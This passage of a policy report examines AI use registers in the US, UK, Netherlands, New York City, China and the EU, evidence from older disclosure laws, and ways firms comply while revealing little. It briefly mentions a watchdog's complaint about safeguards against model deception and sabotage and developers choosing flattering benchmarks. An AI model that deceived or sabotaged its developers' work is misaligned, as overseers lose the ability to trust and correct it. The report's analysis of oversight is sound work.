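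After losing staff in 2025, the IRS suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name and a contact. Its officials preferred a partial entry to none. That seems right for a list meant to show where AI is in use, since an auditor can learn whom to ask from even a bare entry.

The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory until March 2026, two months after that year's deadline and more than three years after Congress required inventories by law. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024. It had also used machine learning to detect fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. Officials told GAO they could not work out why the agency had never published an inventory. GAO had found similar problems earlier, when only five of the 20 ag

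encies' inventories it reviewed for fiscal year 2022 were comprehensive.

### From seven records to 125

In November 2021, the UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools. It was voluntary, and most public bodies did not use it. By March 2024 the register had seven records, and only eight of 32 organisations in a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied, according to Computer Weekly.

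The UK government had announced a month earlier that central departments would have to use the standard (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*). A parliamentary committee complained that there were still only 33 records (The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*). By May 2025 there were 59, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months (Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025)). *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 in spring 2026, and Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136 from 73 public bodies.

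The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* states that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year, and that this gave officials a "full picture". The picture could be full only if departments had identified all their tools. The records also leave out newer tools and those of the many public bodies attached to departments.

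The voluntary scheme seems to have missed many tools. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, launched its own register of automated government tools in February 2023 with 41 entries, and had 55 by October (Public Law Project, *The Tracking Automated Government register*, 2023). Five months later the official register still had seven. The charity rated 38 of its 55 tools as having low transparency (Stuart, *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, a post on a forum for welfare advisers). The two registers use different definitions, but the charity found far more tools even though it had no power to make departments answer.

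The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022. The country's Court of Audit later surveyed 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. In October 2024, the Court reported that only about 5% of these, or roughly 22, were in the register. The register had hundreds of entries by then, but many were for simpler algorithms or came from municipalities. A long register can therefore still miss most of the AI in use. The Court could measure this gap only by asking the organisations directly, and its total may be too low because it relied on their answers.

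### New York City takes agencies at their word

New York City's Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. It is separate from Local Law 144, which covers employers. A tool counts if it uses AI or similar data analysis, helps to make decisions or carry out policy, and materially affects the public. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 a year earlier. The 86 tools came from 19 of the 58 participating agencies. The report also names the 39 agencies that reported none, so anyone can challenge their claims.

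The best entries are informative. The child welfare agency describes a model that predicts which children under investigation are most likely to suffer serious abuse in the next two years. The agency opens about 50,000 investigations a year, and a quality team can review about 3,000 of them, which the model selects. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see its scores. The entry states how much data was used to build the model and from which years, but it gives no error rate, so a parent could not learn from it how often the model is wrong.

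New York City's Department of Buildings reported no tools. At a hearing in October 2024, City Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why it hadn't listed a tool for finding defects in building facades, which the State Comptroller had discussed in an audit. Alex Foard of the city's technology office answered that agencies decide what to report and certify that they have complied, and "we accept that certification" (citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024)).

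The department may have reported zero in good faith. It allowed inspectors to use AI to look for defects but didn't require them to say whether they had, according to the local newspaper Forum. It therefore had no reliable way to know whether they were using it. The department reported zero again for 2025.

On August 27, 2026, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published a follow-up audit of how New York City governs its own AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from the first audit in 2023. Smart Cities Dive reports that agencies were not clearly reporting their tools to the technology office or the public, and still disagreed about what counts as AI.

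The technology office responded that its latest list had a record number of tools. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a record list can still be missing most tools. The new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is more promising, since it will examine agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. City law required the mayor to set it up by June 2026. By late summer it had money for six posts, but the city had announced nothing about its work.

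### Registers that cover companies

Since March 2022, companies in China have had to file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The rule covers recommendation algorithms, broadly defined, in services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company has ten working days after launch to submit the algorithm's type and purpose, an assessment of its own security, and a text for publication. If it hides facts or submits false material, the regulator can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, fine the company up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

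The Chinese regulator's first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms. Some of them assign orders to couriers at food delivery companies, so the register covers software that manages workers as well as software that chooses videos. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, studied the filing instructions and early entries for *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022). They found that companies had to tell the regulator about their training data, including any biometric information, but the published descriptions were short and general. The public can learn what kind of algorithm a company has, but little about how it affects them.

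Later rules added generative AI but exempt organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer's unreleased model can therefore stay off the list, no matter how much of the company's research it does.

The EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems. The company that provides such a system must register it, with a description of its purpose, the information it uses and how it works. Public bodies must also register their use of these systems, but private firms generally don't have to. If 500 employers buy the same program for screening CVs, the database will contain one entry for the program and won't show job applicants which employers use it. An employer that builds its own program counts as the provider and must register it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. Coding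 agents at AI companies usually won't appear in the database, because the Act doesn't list AI research among its high-risk uses.

Providers must also register some systems in the database that they have decided are not high-risk. A recruitment program might fall into this group if it performs only a narrow clerical task. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025 to save companies the paperwork, but the Council and Parliament kept it in the 2026 amendments. Keeping it helps outsiders, who will be able to see which companies have exempted themselves and dispute their reasoning. The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, so there is no evidence yet on whether companies will register.

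### What came to light, and who noticed

Registers tend to add details about systems that reporters have already revealed. For example, reporters had revealed that ICE agents were using a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. Its supplier remained an open question until the federal inventory published in January 2026 listed the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The same inventory described a tool from the software company Palantir that uses generative AI to extract information for deportation officers from rap sheets and warrants, FedScoop reported.

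Registers can also reveal uses that nobody had complained about. FedScoop found register entries for two tools at a federal agency for children and families that check grants and job descriptions for conflicts with President Trump's orders on diversity programmes. An applicant who lost a grant would have had little chance of discovering the tools alone. It is hard to say how often registers are the first to reveal a use, because no register records what outsiders already knew. Journalists, campaigners or auditors usually seem to be the first to reveal the most contested systems.

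Those groups are also the main known readers. Tech Policy Press's *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* (2026) used the Homeland Security inventory to show that the department had more than 200 uses of AI, almost 40% more than in July 2025. GAO used agencies' inventories to study generative AI. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* describes British research in which members of the public seldom looked for such information themselves but wanted specialists to be able to examine it. A downloadable list with stable identifiers serves these readers better than a user-friendly web page. Some federal agencies don't keep the same identifier for a system from year to year, so readers can't tell a new system from a renamed one.

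Requiring organisations to report seems to have increased reporting the most. The UK register grew slowly for more than two years while it was voluntary, then quickly once departments had to use it and Parliament was asking about gaps. Clear rules on what to include also helped. NASA's list grew after the reporting requirements changed, and IRS criminal investigators planned to add seven tools once they found the instructions clearer. Outside audits led to new entries too. The IRS began to list ID.me's systems after GAO pointed out that they were missing. AI use was growing throughout, so none of these cases isolates the effect of a single rule.

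Attaching consequences to a register entry has mixed effects. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. Around that deadline, several agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from entries.

A register of private firms' AI would have the same problems with definitions, contractors and self-reporting as government registers, and it would be harder to check. Governments know how many agencies they have, and auditors such as GAO can question staff and read internal lists. No comparable office can routinely do this at an ordinary employer, and firms also worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. But a regulator can fine a company more easily than one part of a government can punish another, and large banks already keep confidential inventories of their models. To find firms that enter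 nothing, the regulator would need a list of the firms it covers, a rule that each must report even if it has nothing to register, and access to records of their software purchases.

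## When has compulsory disclosure changed what firms do in other fields?

A 1986 law requires American factories to report their toxic releases, Danish employers have had to report on gender pay gaps since the law changed in 2006, and Los Angeles restaurants have displayed hygiene grades since 1998. Economists have measured the effects of all three rules, and other researchers have since challenged the best-known finding.

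### From a report to a change in conduct

A disclosure rule changes what a firm does only if the firm reports accurately, someone reads the report, that reader can act on it, and the firm expects that reaction and cares about it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) calls this sequence an action cycle. If each of the four steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only 24% of the time.

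Fung and colleagues argue that people use new information if it helps them do something they already want to do, reaches them when and where they make the decision, and is easy to understand. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. A report on a hospital's medical errors often meets none, because patients may arrive in an emergency, have little choice of hospital and rely on their doctor's advice.

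Even when people respond to the information, a disclosure policy may not achieve its aim. For example, a nutrition label intended to reduce heart disease will not lower a dieter's risk if she uses it to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat.

Fung and colleagues examined eight American disclosure policies. They rated company accounts, restaurant grades and data on mortgage lending as highly effective, and nutrition labels, reports of toxic releases and warnings about workplace chemicals as moderately effective. They rated reports on medical errors and advance notices of layoffs as ineffective. Layoff notices usually reach workers too late for anyone to change the employer's decision. New York added its question about AI to notices of this kind. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a later book covering 18 policies, concludes that such policies are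 often ineffective or counterproductive.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they argue that disclosure chronically fails because lawmakers, firms and readers would have to do too many unlikely things correctly. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". *Defending Disclosure*, a review of their book in The Regulatory Review, replies that they ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work.

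The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticise the standard information, such as loan terms or surgical risks, that a firm must give to someone facing an unfamiliar choice. Their criticism applies well to individual notices about AI, since a job applicant who reads that an employer uses an automated tool has probably never heard of the tool and may have no other job to apply for. It applies less well to pollution data, which can be useful as long as regulators read them, even if residents never do.

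### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within two months, Los Angeles County introduced cards showing each restaurant's grade from its latest hygiene inspection, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display them. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, used inspection records, tax data and hospital admissions to measure what changed.

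Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, so customers were acting on the grades. Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie checked whether fewer people became ill. They estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

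This result became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The researchers initially believed the result too. But while planning an experiment with grades in Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles data over a much longer period.

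Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak in the years before the grades, and illness then fell across the region. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not introduced grades and found the same apparent effect.

They also found that the original statistical model wrongly assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Between 1995 and 1999, foodborne admissions fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both. The model averaged the two trends outside Los Angeles, which made the fall inside the county look exceptional. When the model allowed each type of illness its own trend, the estimated effect of the grades was close to zero.

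The result depends partly on which places Los Angeles is compared with. When it was compared with the rest of California, the corrected model still showed some benefit from compulsory grades. That benefit was no longer statistically significant once Ho and colleagues included campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but agreed that the fall in illness was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for this and found no significant evidence of it. Since illness fell by as much in those counties as in Los Angeles, the grades' indirect effect there would have to be as large as their direct effect in Los Angeles, which seems unlikely.

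Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But without the fall in illness, it is harder to know whether the higher scores reflect cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and also mentions grade inflation in San Diego.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, adds to the evidence that customers respond to disclosure. It found that posting the scores reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second one. The city already had the scores, so much of the benefit came from showing them where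 people choose a restaurant.

### Factories that estimate their own pollution

In 1984, a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Congress responded two years later by requiring American factories to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999 (Currie and Schmieder, 2008, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*).

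It is less clear how far actual pollution fell. Currie and Schmieder describe an audit of plants that had reported large changes. The audit found that changes in operations and production explained more than 90% of the reductions. But *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in measured air pollution.

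De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow this pattern, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates.

A plant can file an inaccurate report without being dishonest. According to EPA's *Air Pollutant Report Help*, the agency does not prescribe how plants calculate their releases, and accuracy varies widely. Plants often use standard emission factors instead of measuring. If the factor for a valve is two pounds a year, a plant with 1,000 valves reports 2,000 pounds, whether the valves are new or leaking badly.

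The EPA later required 20 industrial plants to put temporary air monitors around their perimeters. A ProPublica reporter compared the readings with the levels the EPA had calculated from the companies' own estimates (Song, 2025). The readings were higher in 36 of 37 comparisons. Benzene, which can cause cancer, was at 37 times the calculated level at a Pennsylvania plant that makes coke for steelmaking, and vinyl chloride was at 156 times the calculated level at a chemical plant in Louisiana. The EPA said it had not determined the cause of the discrepancy. Pollution from neighbouring plants might explain some of it, but random errors in the EPA's calculations would not make the calculated levels too low nearly every time.

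Permanent monitors did lead to lower pollution at oil refineries. A rule from about a decade ago required refineries to measure benzene at their perimeters and reduce emissions if the readings exceeded a set level. Song reports that benzene levels near refineries soon fell sharply. One refinery in New Mexico had measured more than 100 times the predicted level, but met the standard by 2022. Because the rule combined measurement with a duty to fix leaks, the drop doesn't show that publishing the readings would have been enough. In 2025 the Trump administration halted plans to extend monitoring to more than 130 other plants.

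Few residents used the Toxics Release Inventory. According to Fung and colleagues, it had no apparent effect on house prices, and most campaign groups did not make it central to their work. Heavy polluters' share prices fell after the first data release, but there was little sign of a lasting market reaction. The most important readers were legislators and regulators, who used the figures to argue for stricter rules. Some manufacturers promised drastic cuts almost a year before the first figures came out, which suggests that they were responding to the reaction they expected the figures to cause.

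Other companies switched to unlisted chemicals or changed only how they calculated their releases. Newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, which misled people and encouraged factories to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the danger. A plant could improve its ranking by releasing 1,000 fewer pounds of a mild chemical, even if it released 10 more pounds of a very harmful one.

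Currie and Schmieder found that infants' health was worse in years when reported releases of chemicals in their county were higher, especially chemicals known to harm development. They calculated that the fall in releases of one solvent, toluene, accounted for 3.2% of the decline in infant mortality over the period, or about 220 fewer deaths in 2000. This is evidence that less pollution saves lives, but it doesn't show that disclosure caused the fall in pollution.

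### Pay gaps in Denmark and Britain

A Danish law requires firms with at least 35 employees to compile wage statistics separately for men and women, so researchers could compare firms just above that size with slightly smaller ones. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) found that the law reduced the pay gap by two percentage points, or 13% of its previous size. The study used government records on workers' pay, so firms could not have produced the result by changing how they filled in a form.

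In a draft of the paper, Bennedsen and colleagues (2018) described the same two-point fall as a 7% reduction. The percentage in the published version implies an initial gap of about 15 points, while the one in the draft implies about 29. The fall in points is therefore more reliable than the percentage.

The gap narrowed mainly because men's wages grew more slowly. Suppose men earn 100 kroner an hour and women 85, and everyone would normally get a 3% rise. If women get the rise but men's pay increases only to 100.6 kroner, the gap falls from 15% to 13%. Pay becomes more equal, which was the law's aim, but women may earn no more than they would have without it. The 2018 draft also found that the law reduced firms' productivity.

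Since 2017, Britain has required employers with at least 250 staff to publish their pay gaps on a public, searchable government website. The economist Jack Blundell estimated that this narrowed the gap at those employers by 1.6 percentage points, again mainly through men's wages. Danish firms had to report theirs only to staff, and the effect was about as large. The two countries differ in many ways, but the similar effects suggest that firms may respond even when only their own employees see the figures.

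### When the main readers are not the people affected

American banks must disclose their mortgage lending by borrowers' race, sex and income and by neighbourhood. Campaign groups used the data to compare banks and negotiate for more loans to minority borrowers, though a single rejected borrower can learn little from them. Regulators also considered a bank's lending when it asked to merge with another. Fung and colleagues cite research showing that banks tended to improve their lending before asking to merge, and that minority groups gained better access to mortgages in the 1990s. The effect of disclosure is hard to separate from that of the merger rules, since each strengthened the other.

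Warnings about workplace chemicals had a similar indirect effect. Workers could understand only about 60% of the information in the safety sheets employers had to provide, and many sheets were inaccurate. Yet 30% of employers in one survey had switched to safer chemicals, perhaps partly because they feared being sued.

| | Did outsiders or staff learn more? | Did firms change? | Did the intended people benefit? |
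|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles | Yes, from government inspections | Probably, though lenient inspectors may explain part of the rise in scores | Unproven, because the fall in illness is disputed |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, but many figures were inaccurate | Partly; monitors do not always confirm the reported cuts | Probably, where pollution fell, but disclosure's share is unknown |
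| Pay statistics, Denmark | Yes | Yes; the gap fell by two points | Pay became more equal, mainly because men's grew more slowly |
| Mortgage data, United States | Yes | Yes, with pressure from regulators | Access to loans improved, but disclosure's share is unclear |

### Which of these conditions does internal AI use meet?

All of these rules used standard units, such as a grade, a weight or a difference in hourly pay. New York City's hiring audits also use one, the impact ratio. Automated AI research has no standard unit, so readers can't rank OpenAI and Anthropic by the figures they publish. The toxics data show that a poor standard can also do harm. If a law required every developer to report the share of its code written by AI, companies and journalists might focus on that figure even if it had little to do with risk.

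Most of the rules also have triggers that outsiders can check. They can find out fairly easily whether a British employer has 250 staff or a building contains a restaurant. The trigger for the Toxics Release Inventory is harder to check because it includes the quantity of each chemical a plant uses. The EPA carried out more than 3,200 inspections in the programme's first five years and fined 683 facilities for failing to report, according to Currie and Schmieder. Hiring laws that depend on how much a manager relies on a score and frontier laws that depend on training compute are harder still to check.

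Publishing reports in one place helps readers compare firms and notice missing reports. The EPA also checks the toxics reports for errors before publishing them, and compares them with other environmental data the following spring. Internal AI use mostly lacks such a publisher. New York City's audits are scattered across employers' websites, and frontier developers' quarterly summaries are confidential.

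Independent measurement is the most important of these conditions because it can reveal errors that firms don't know about. Restaurants had inspectors, refineries had air monitors, and the Danish researchers had government pay records. Nothing comparable regularly measures how much of a developer's research is done by AI. METR's work at Anthropic came closest, but it depended on the company's invitation. New York City's hiring auditors are independent, but they often rely on vendors' data.

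The remaining condition is that someone who reads the disclosure can make the firm respond. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C for hygiene, but most job applicants can't realistically turn down an employer because of its software, and customers can't boycott an internal model that nobody sells. Regulators have more power to make firms respond, as they did with toxic releases and mortgages. Staff may also have more power, since AI companies compete for researchers and the Danish employers responded to a law that informed only their workers.

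Hiring tools are the use of AI most like mortgage lending. Employers or vendors already hold records of whom a tool selects, and regulators and campaign groups could compare the results by race and sex if a central office published them. Automated AI research is more like the coke plant, where thousands of small leaks add up to a total that the company may not know. A developer would have to start measuring its agents' work consistently before it could report on it accurately.

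## How can firms comply and still reveal little?

Firms can often hide their use of AI without breaking a disclosure rule. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They studied the EU's AI Act when it was too new to have produced many examples, so most of their cases are predictions or come from other industries. New York City's hiring law has produced more direct evidence.

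### When withholding is cheaper

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows two advantages of letting people report their own violations. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect violators who come forward, and those violators face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. But a firm has a financial reason to come forward only if reporting costs it no more than staying silent. Suppose a factory that spills a chemical has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $100,000. Its expected fine is $10,000, so the authority could encourage reporting by charging $9,000 to factories that report their own spills.

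New York City's hiring law gives employers a reason to withhold their audits, because publishing a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city has a one-in-17 chance of catching an employer that withholds its audit, the expected fine is about $32,000 a year. Suppose that publishing would raise the chance of a discrimination suit that year by two percentage points, and that a suit would cost $3 million. The expected cost of publishing would then be $60,000, about $28,000 more than the expected fine for withholding.

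The figures for the lawsuit are invented. The one-in-17 chance comes from the state's review of published audits, which found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one. It isn't a measured detection rate, and the review didn't cover employers that had published nothing. The calculation also assumes one violation a day and the maximum fine for each, although the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. On these assumptions, the city would have to catch about one in nine employers to make publishing cheaper.

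Larger fines might not solve the problem, because they also give firms more reason to argue that a rule doesn't cover them. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines for the worst violations reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A firm facing these amounts has good reason to obey the Act's wording but try to interpret it as requiring very little.

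Firms may also get little credit for openness. *Unmitigated* (2026) finds that most of the world's largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. It argues that those that do may attract criticism because disclosure is still unusual.

Lawmakers could make employers more willing to publish honest audits by preventing applicants from using them as evidence in court. But this would make it harder for people to prove that a tool had harmed them, and an employer might publish a terrible audit just to get the protection. A better compromise might be to protect the employer for six months, and only if it fixes the disparity in that time.

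### Describing the tool as advisory

Fleischer-Black reports in *NYC AI Audit Law* that several employers dropped plans for audits after New York City narrowed its definition of a hiring tool in April 2023. Paul White, who audits employers, said these clients had concluded that the law didn't cover them because people were involved enough in their decisions. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer, thought this position was reasonable for many companies, but acknowledged that recruiters often won't read the lowest-ranked applications. Applicants whose applications go unread are rejected on their ranking alone.

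Vendors benefit from a narrow definition too. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, which Derek Mobley sued, has proposed rules that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a decision.

A law could instead presume that software rejected any applicant whose file nobody opened. Employers would have to log who opened each file, but an inspector could check these logs more easily than a description of how recruiters think. Recruiters might respond by briefly opening every file without reading it.

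*Null Compliance* favours a broader rule that would prevent this by covering any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking. More employers would have to pay for audits, and some might try what Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing", adding ordinary software to an AI system and arguing that the result isn't AI. For example, a language model could label each CV as showing leadership or not, and a one-line program could reject those without the label. To prevent this, the law would have to cover the whole process from application to decision. It would then need an exemption for simple factual checks, such as whether a nurse has a licence.

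### Leaving the facts with the vendor

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection makes employers and employment agencies responsible for auditing and giving notice, and the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. An employer without its vendor's data can therefore truthfully say it doesn't know how its tool treats different groups.

A vendor can try to pass responsibility to its customer. According to Yew and colleagues, Microsoft argued that data protection law required a school, not Microsoft, to give students information about their data, because the school controlled it. Yew and colleagues expect similar disputes under the AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on a system's provider. A vendor could define its product's purpose so narrowly that a customer who uses it for anything else takes on the provider's duties. The customer could adjust the system's instructions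 rather than retrain it, and argue that it had not changed the system enough to become the provider.

New York City could forbid employers to use a tool unless its vendor has agreed by contract to supply the data for an audit and answer the regulator's questions. Large employers could probably insist on this, but small ones might pay more or lose access to some tools. Another problem is that vendors might supply only figures that combine data from all their customers.

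### Reporting totals that hide the important use

New York City already allows audits to combine employers' data. Fleischer-Black describes one that NBCUniversal published for a tool called SmartAssistant, which covered 4.1 million applications to several employers. No group had an impact ratio below 0.82. Nothing suggests that NBCUniversal's own results were worse, but readers couldn't have told from the audit. An invented example of the same size shows how completely a combined figure can hide one employer:

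| | Men who applied | Share selected | Women who applied | Share selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other employers | 2,045,000 | 50% | 2,045,000 | 45% | 0.90 |
| One employer | 5,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Published total | 2,050,000 | 50% | 2,050,000 | 45% | 0.90 |

Overall figures could be just as misleading in reports on automated AI research. A developer might truthfully report that people review 30% of its agents' work, even if they review none of the agents' changes to how the developer trains its next model.

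Requiring separate results for each employer is the obvious remedy, but small samples make these results unreliable. The insurer The Hartford published audits of two jobs, which had 140 and 136 applications. Some ratios were well below 0.8, but according to the audit, such figures "may be volatile or meaningless." Employers could exploit this by dividing applicants among so many jobs that most groups became too small to report. Frito-Lay's audit left out 13 groups with fewer than ten applicants each and didn't give the total number of applications. Combining several years of one employer's data would make the results more reliable without mixing in other companies' applicants.

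### Staying below a threshold

Carmakers have designed products around legal categories. Yew and colleagues cite a 2001 Chrysler designed to count as a light truck, which had to meet less demanding environmental rules than a passenger car.

They predict that AI developers could do something similar with compute thresholds by using a large model to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable. Suppose a company trains the large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and the small one with 2 × 10^25. The small model falls below California's threshold of 10^26 if regulators count only the operations used to train it directly, even though it may do most of the company's internal work. Developers could also spread training across many devices, which would make the total hard to measure.

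Yew and colleagues don't document any AI company keeping a model below the threshold to avoid a rule. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it, which isn't evidence of evasion because every developer has commercial reasons to train models more cheaply.

Lawmakers could require a company that has trained one model above the threshold to report on every model that does substantial work for it. This would produce some paperwork about harmless models. It would also give the company a reason to have a separate firm build its smaller models and sell it access, so the requirement would have to cover purchased models.

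### Calling the work research

Yew and colleagues cite whaling as an example of a research exemption that went wrong. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption in international whaling rules for scientific research.

The AI Act's research exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. Yew and colleagues point out that the same team at an AI company may do both research and product work, and that datasets collected only for research sometimes end up in commercial use. A company could classify a project as research even if it knows the work will probably benefit its products. Companies may do this deliberately, but large ones also struggle to trace where their data came from.

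One remedy is to end the exemption as soon as staff use a system's output outside the experiment, for example by adding its code to a product. Companies would have to track that output, which could be expensive. It would be simpler for the exemption to expire 30 days after staff first get access to a model, whatever they call the work. Some long, harmless experiments would then require a report. Companies might also rename a model to restart the 30 days, so the limit should include time spent using earlier versions of the same model.

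### Choosing not to measure

Firms can't disclose results they don't have, and they may avoid collecting information that could expose them to legal action. *Null Compliance* describes this "deliberate ignorance" as a common problem in research on regulated firms.

Gerchick and colleagues found several hiring audits in which applicants of unknown race or sex far outnumbered the rest. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked this information for the vast majority of applicants. The gaps may have an innocent explanation, since applicants can decline to state their race or sex.

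Gerchick and colleagues would require audits to include the selection rate for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. If a tool selected half of the applicants who gave their sex but only a fifth of those who didn't, readers would know that the published ratios might not be typical. Employers already have these numbers, so reporting them would take little work. Some employers might switch to artificial test data instead. One audit that used such data reported equal selection rates for every group.

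Frontier developers can also disclose less by limiting what they measure, because California requires them to summarise only the assessments they make. A list of compulsory tests would fix this, but officials would have to keep updating it as models improved. If developers could choose their own tests, they might pick ones that make a model look less capable and therefore less risky, which Yew and colleagues call "benchmark shopping".

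Some firms audit their AI for bias but keep the results private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged" review of their bias audits, so that they can fix gaps before these become "enforcement liabilities". Privilege generally keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. Such a review is legal and may lead to improvements, but the public may never learn what was wrong. Regulators could do their own analysis if the law required employers to keep the underlying applicant data and hand it over on request. But storing that data would create privacy risks for applicants, and employers might respond by recording less of it.

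### Publishing where nobody looks

In *Null Compliance*, fewer than a third of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were bias audits. The lawyer James Sherer told Fleischer-Black that some companies may have taken "publish" to mean showing results to job candidates but not to the public.

Another employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply to the researchers, who noted that it might simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

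Gerchick and colleagues suggest that every employer post its audit at a standard address on its own website, with the name of the law and the year of the audit in the address. This would be cheap, and anyone could check thousands of sites automatically. Employers could still post scanned tables that software can't easily read, so the law should also specify a file format.

### Answering late or in vague terms

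A watchdog's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 depended on how to interpret OpenAI's own safety framework. The watchdog read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune that this reading was wrong, but agreed that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model, too late for anyone to object before the release.

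The ambiguity could be honest uncertainty, since it is hard to write rules for models that don't exist yet. A regulator could still require a company to publish any new interpretation 30 days before relying on it, or interpret ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them. The first rule would delay some releases. The second would encourage companies to promise less, so the law would also have to set a minimum for what a framework must promise.

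Firms can reveal as little by delaying as by answering vaguely. The applicant in the Dun & Bradstreet case was still waiting for a proper explanation more than five years after she won a ruling, partly because the local authorities had accepted the company's answer. Daily fines for late answers would encourage firms to respond sooner, but also to send incomplete answers on time. California has accused OpenAI of answering a subpoena partly with blog posts and public information. Precise questions, each with its own deadline, would make incomplete answers easier to spot, though officials would have to know enough about the company to write them.

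### Firms that don't know what they use

Some employers that publish nothing are hiding a tool, but Fleischer-Black's interviews suggest that others really don't know whether the law covers them. Lawyers who advised companies on the law disagreed or weren't sure about whether an employer has relied solely on a tool's output if the tool discards hundreds of CVs and leaves 30 for a recruiter. They were also divided or unsure about how many automatic questions on matters like licences or location an employer can combine before the software becomes the main factor.

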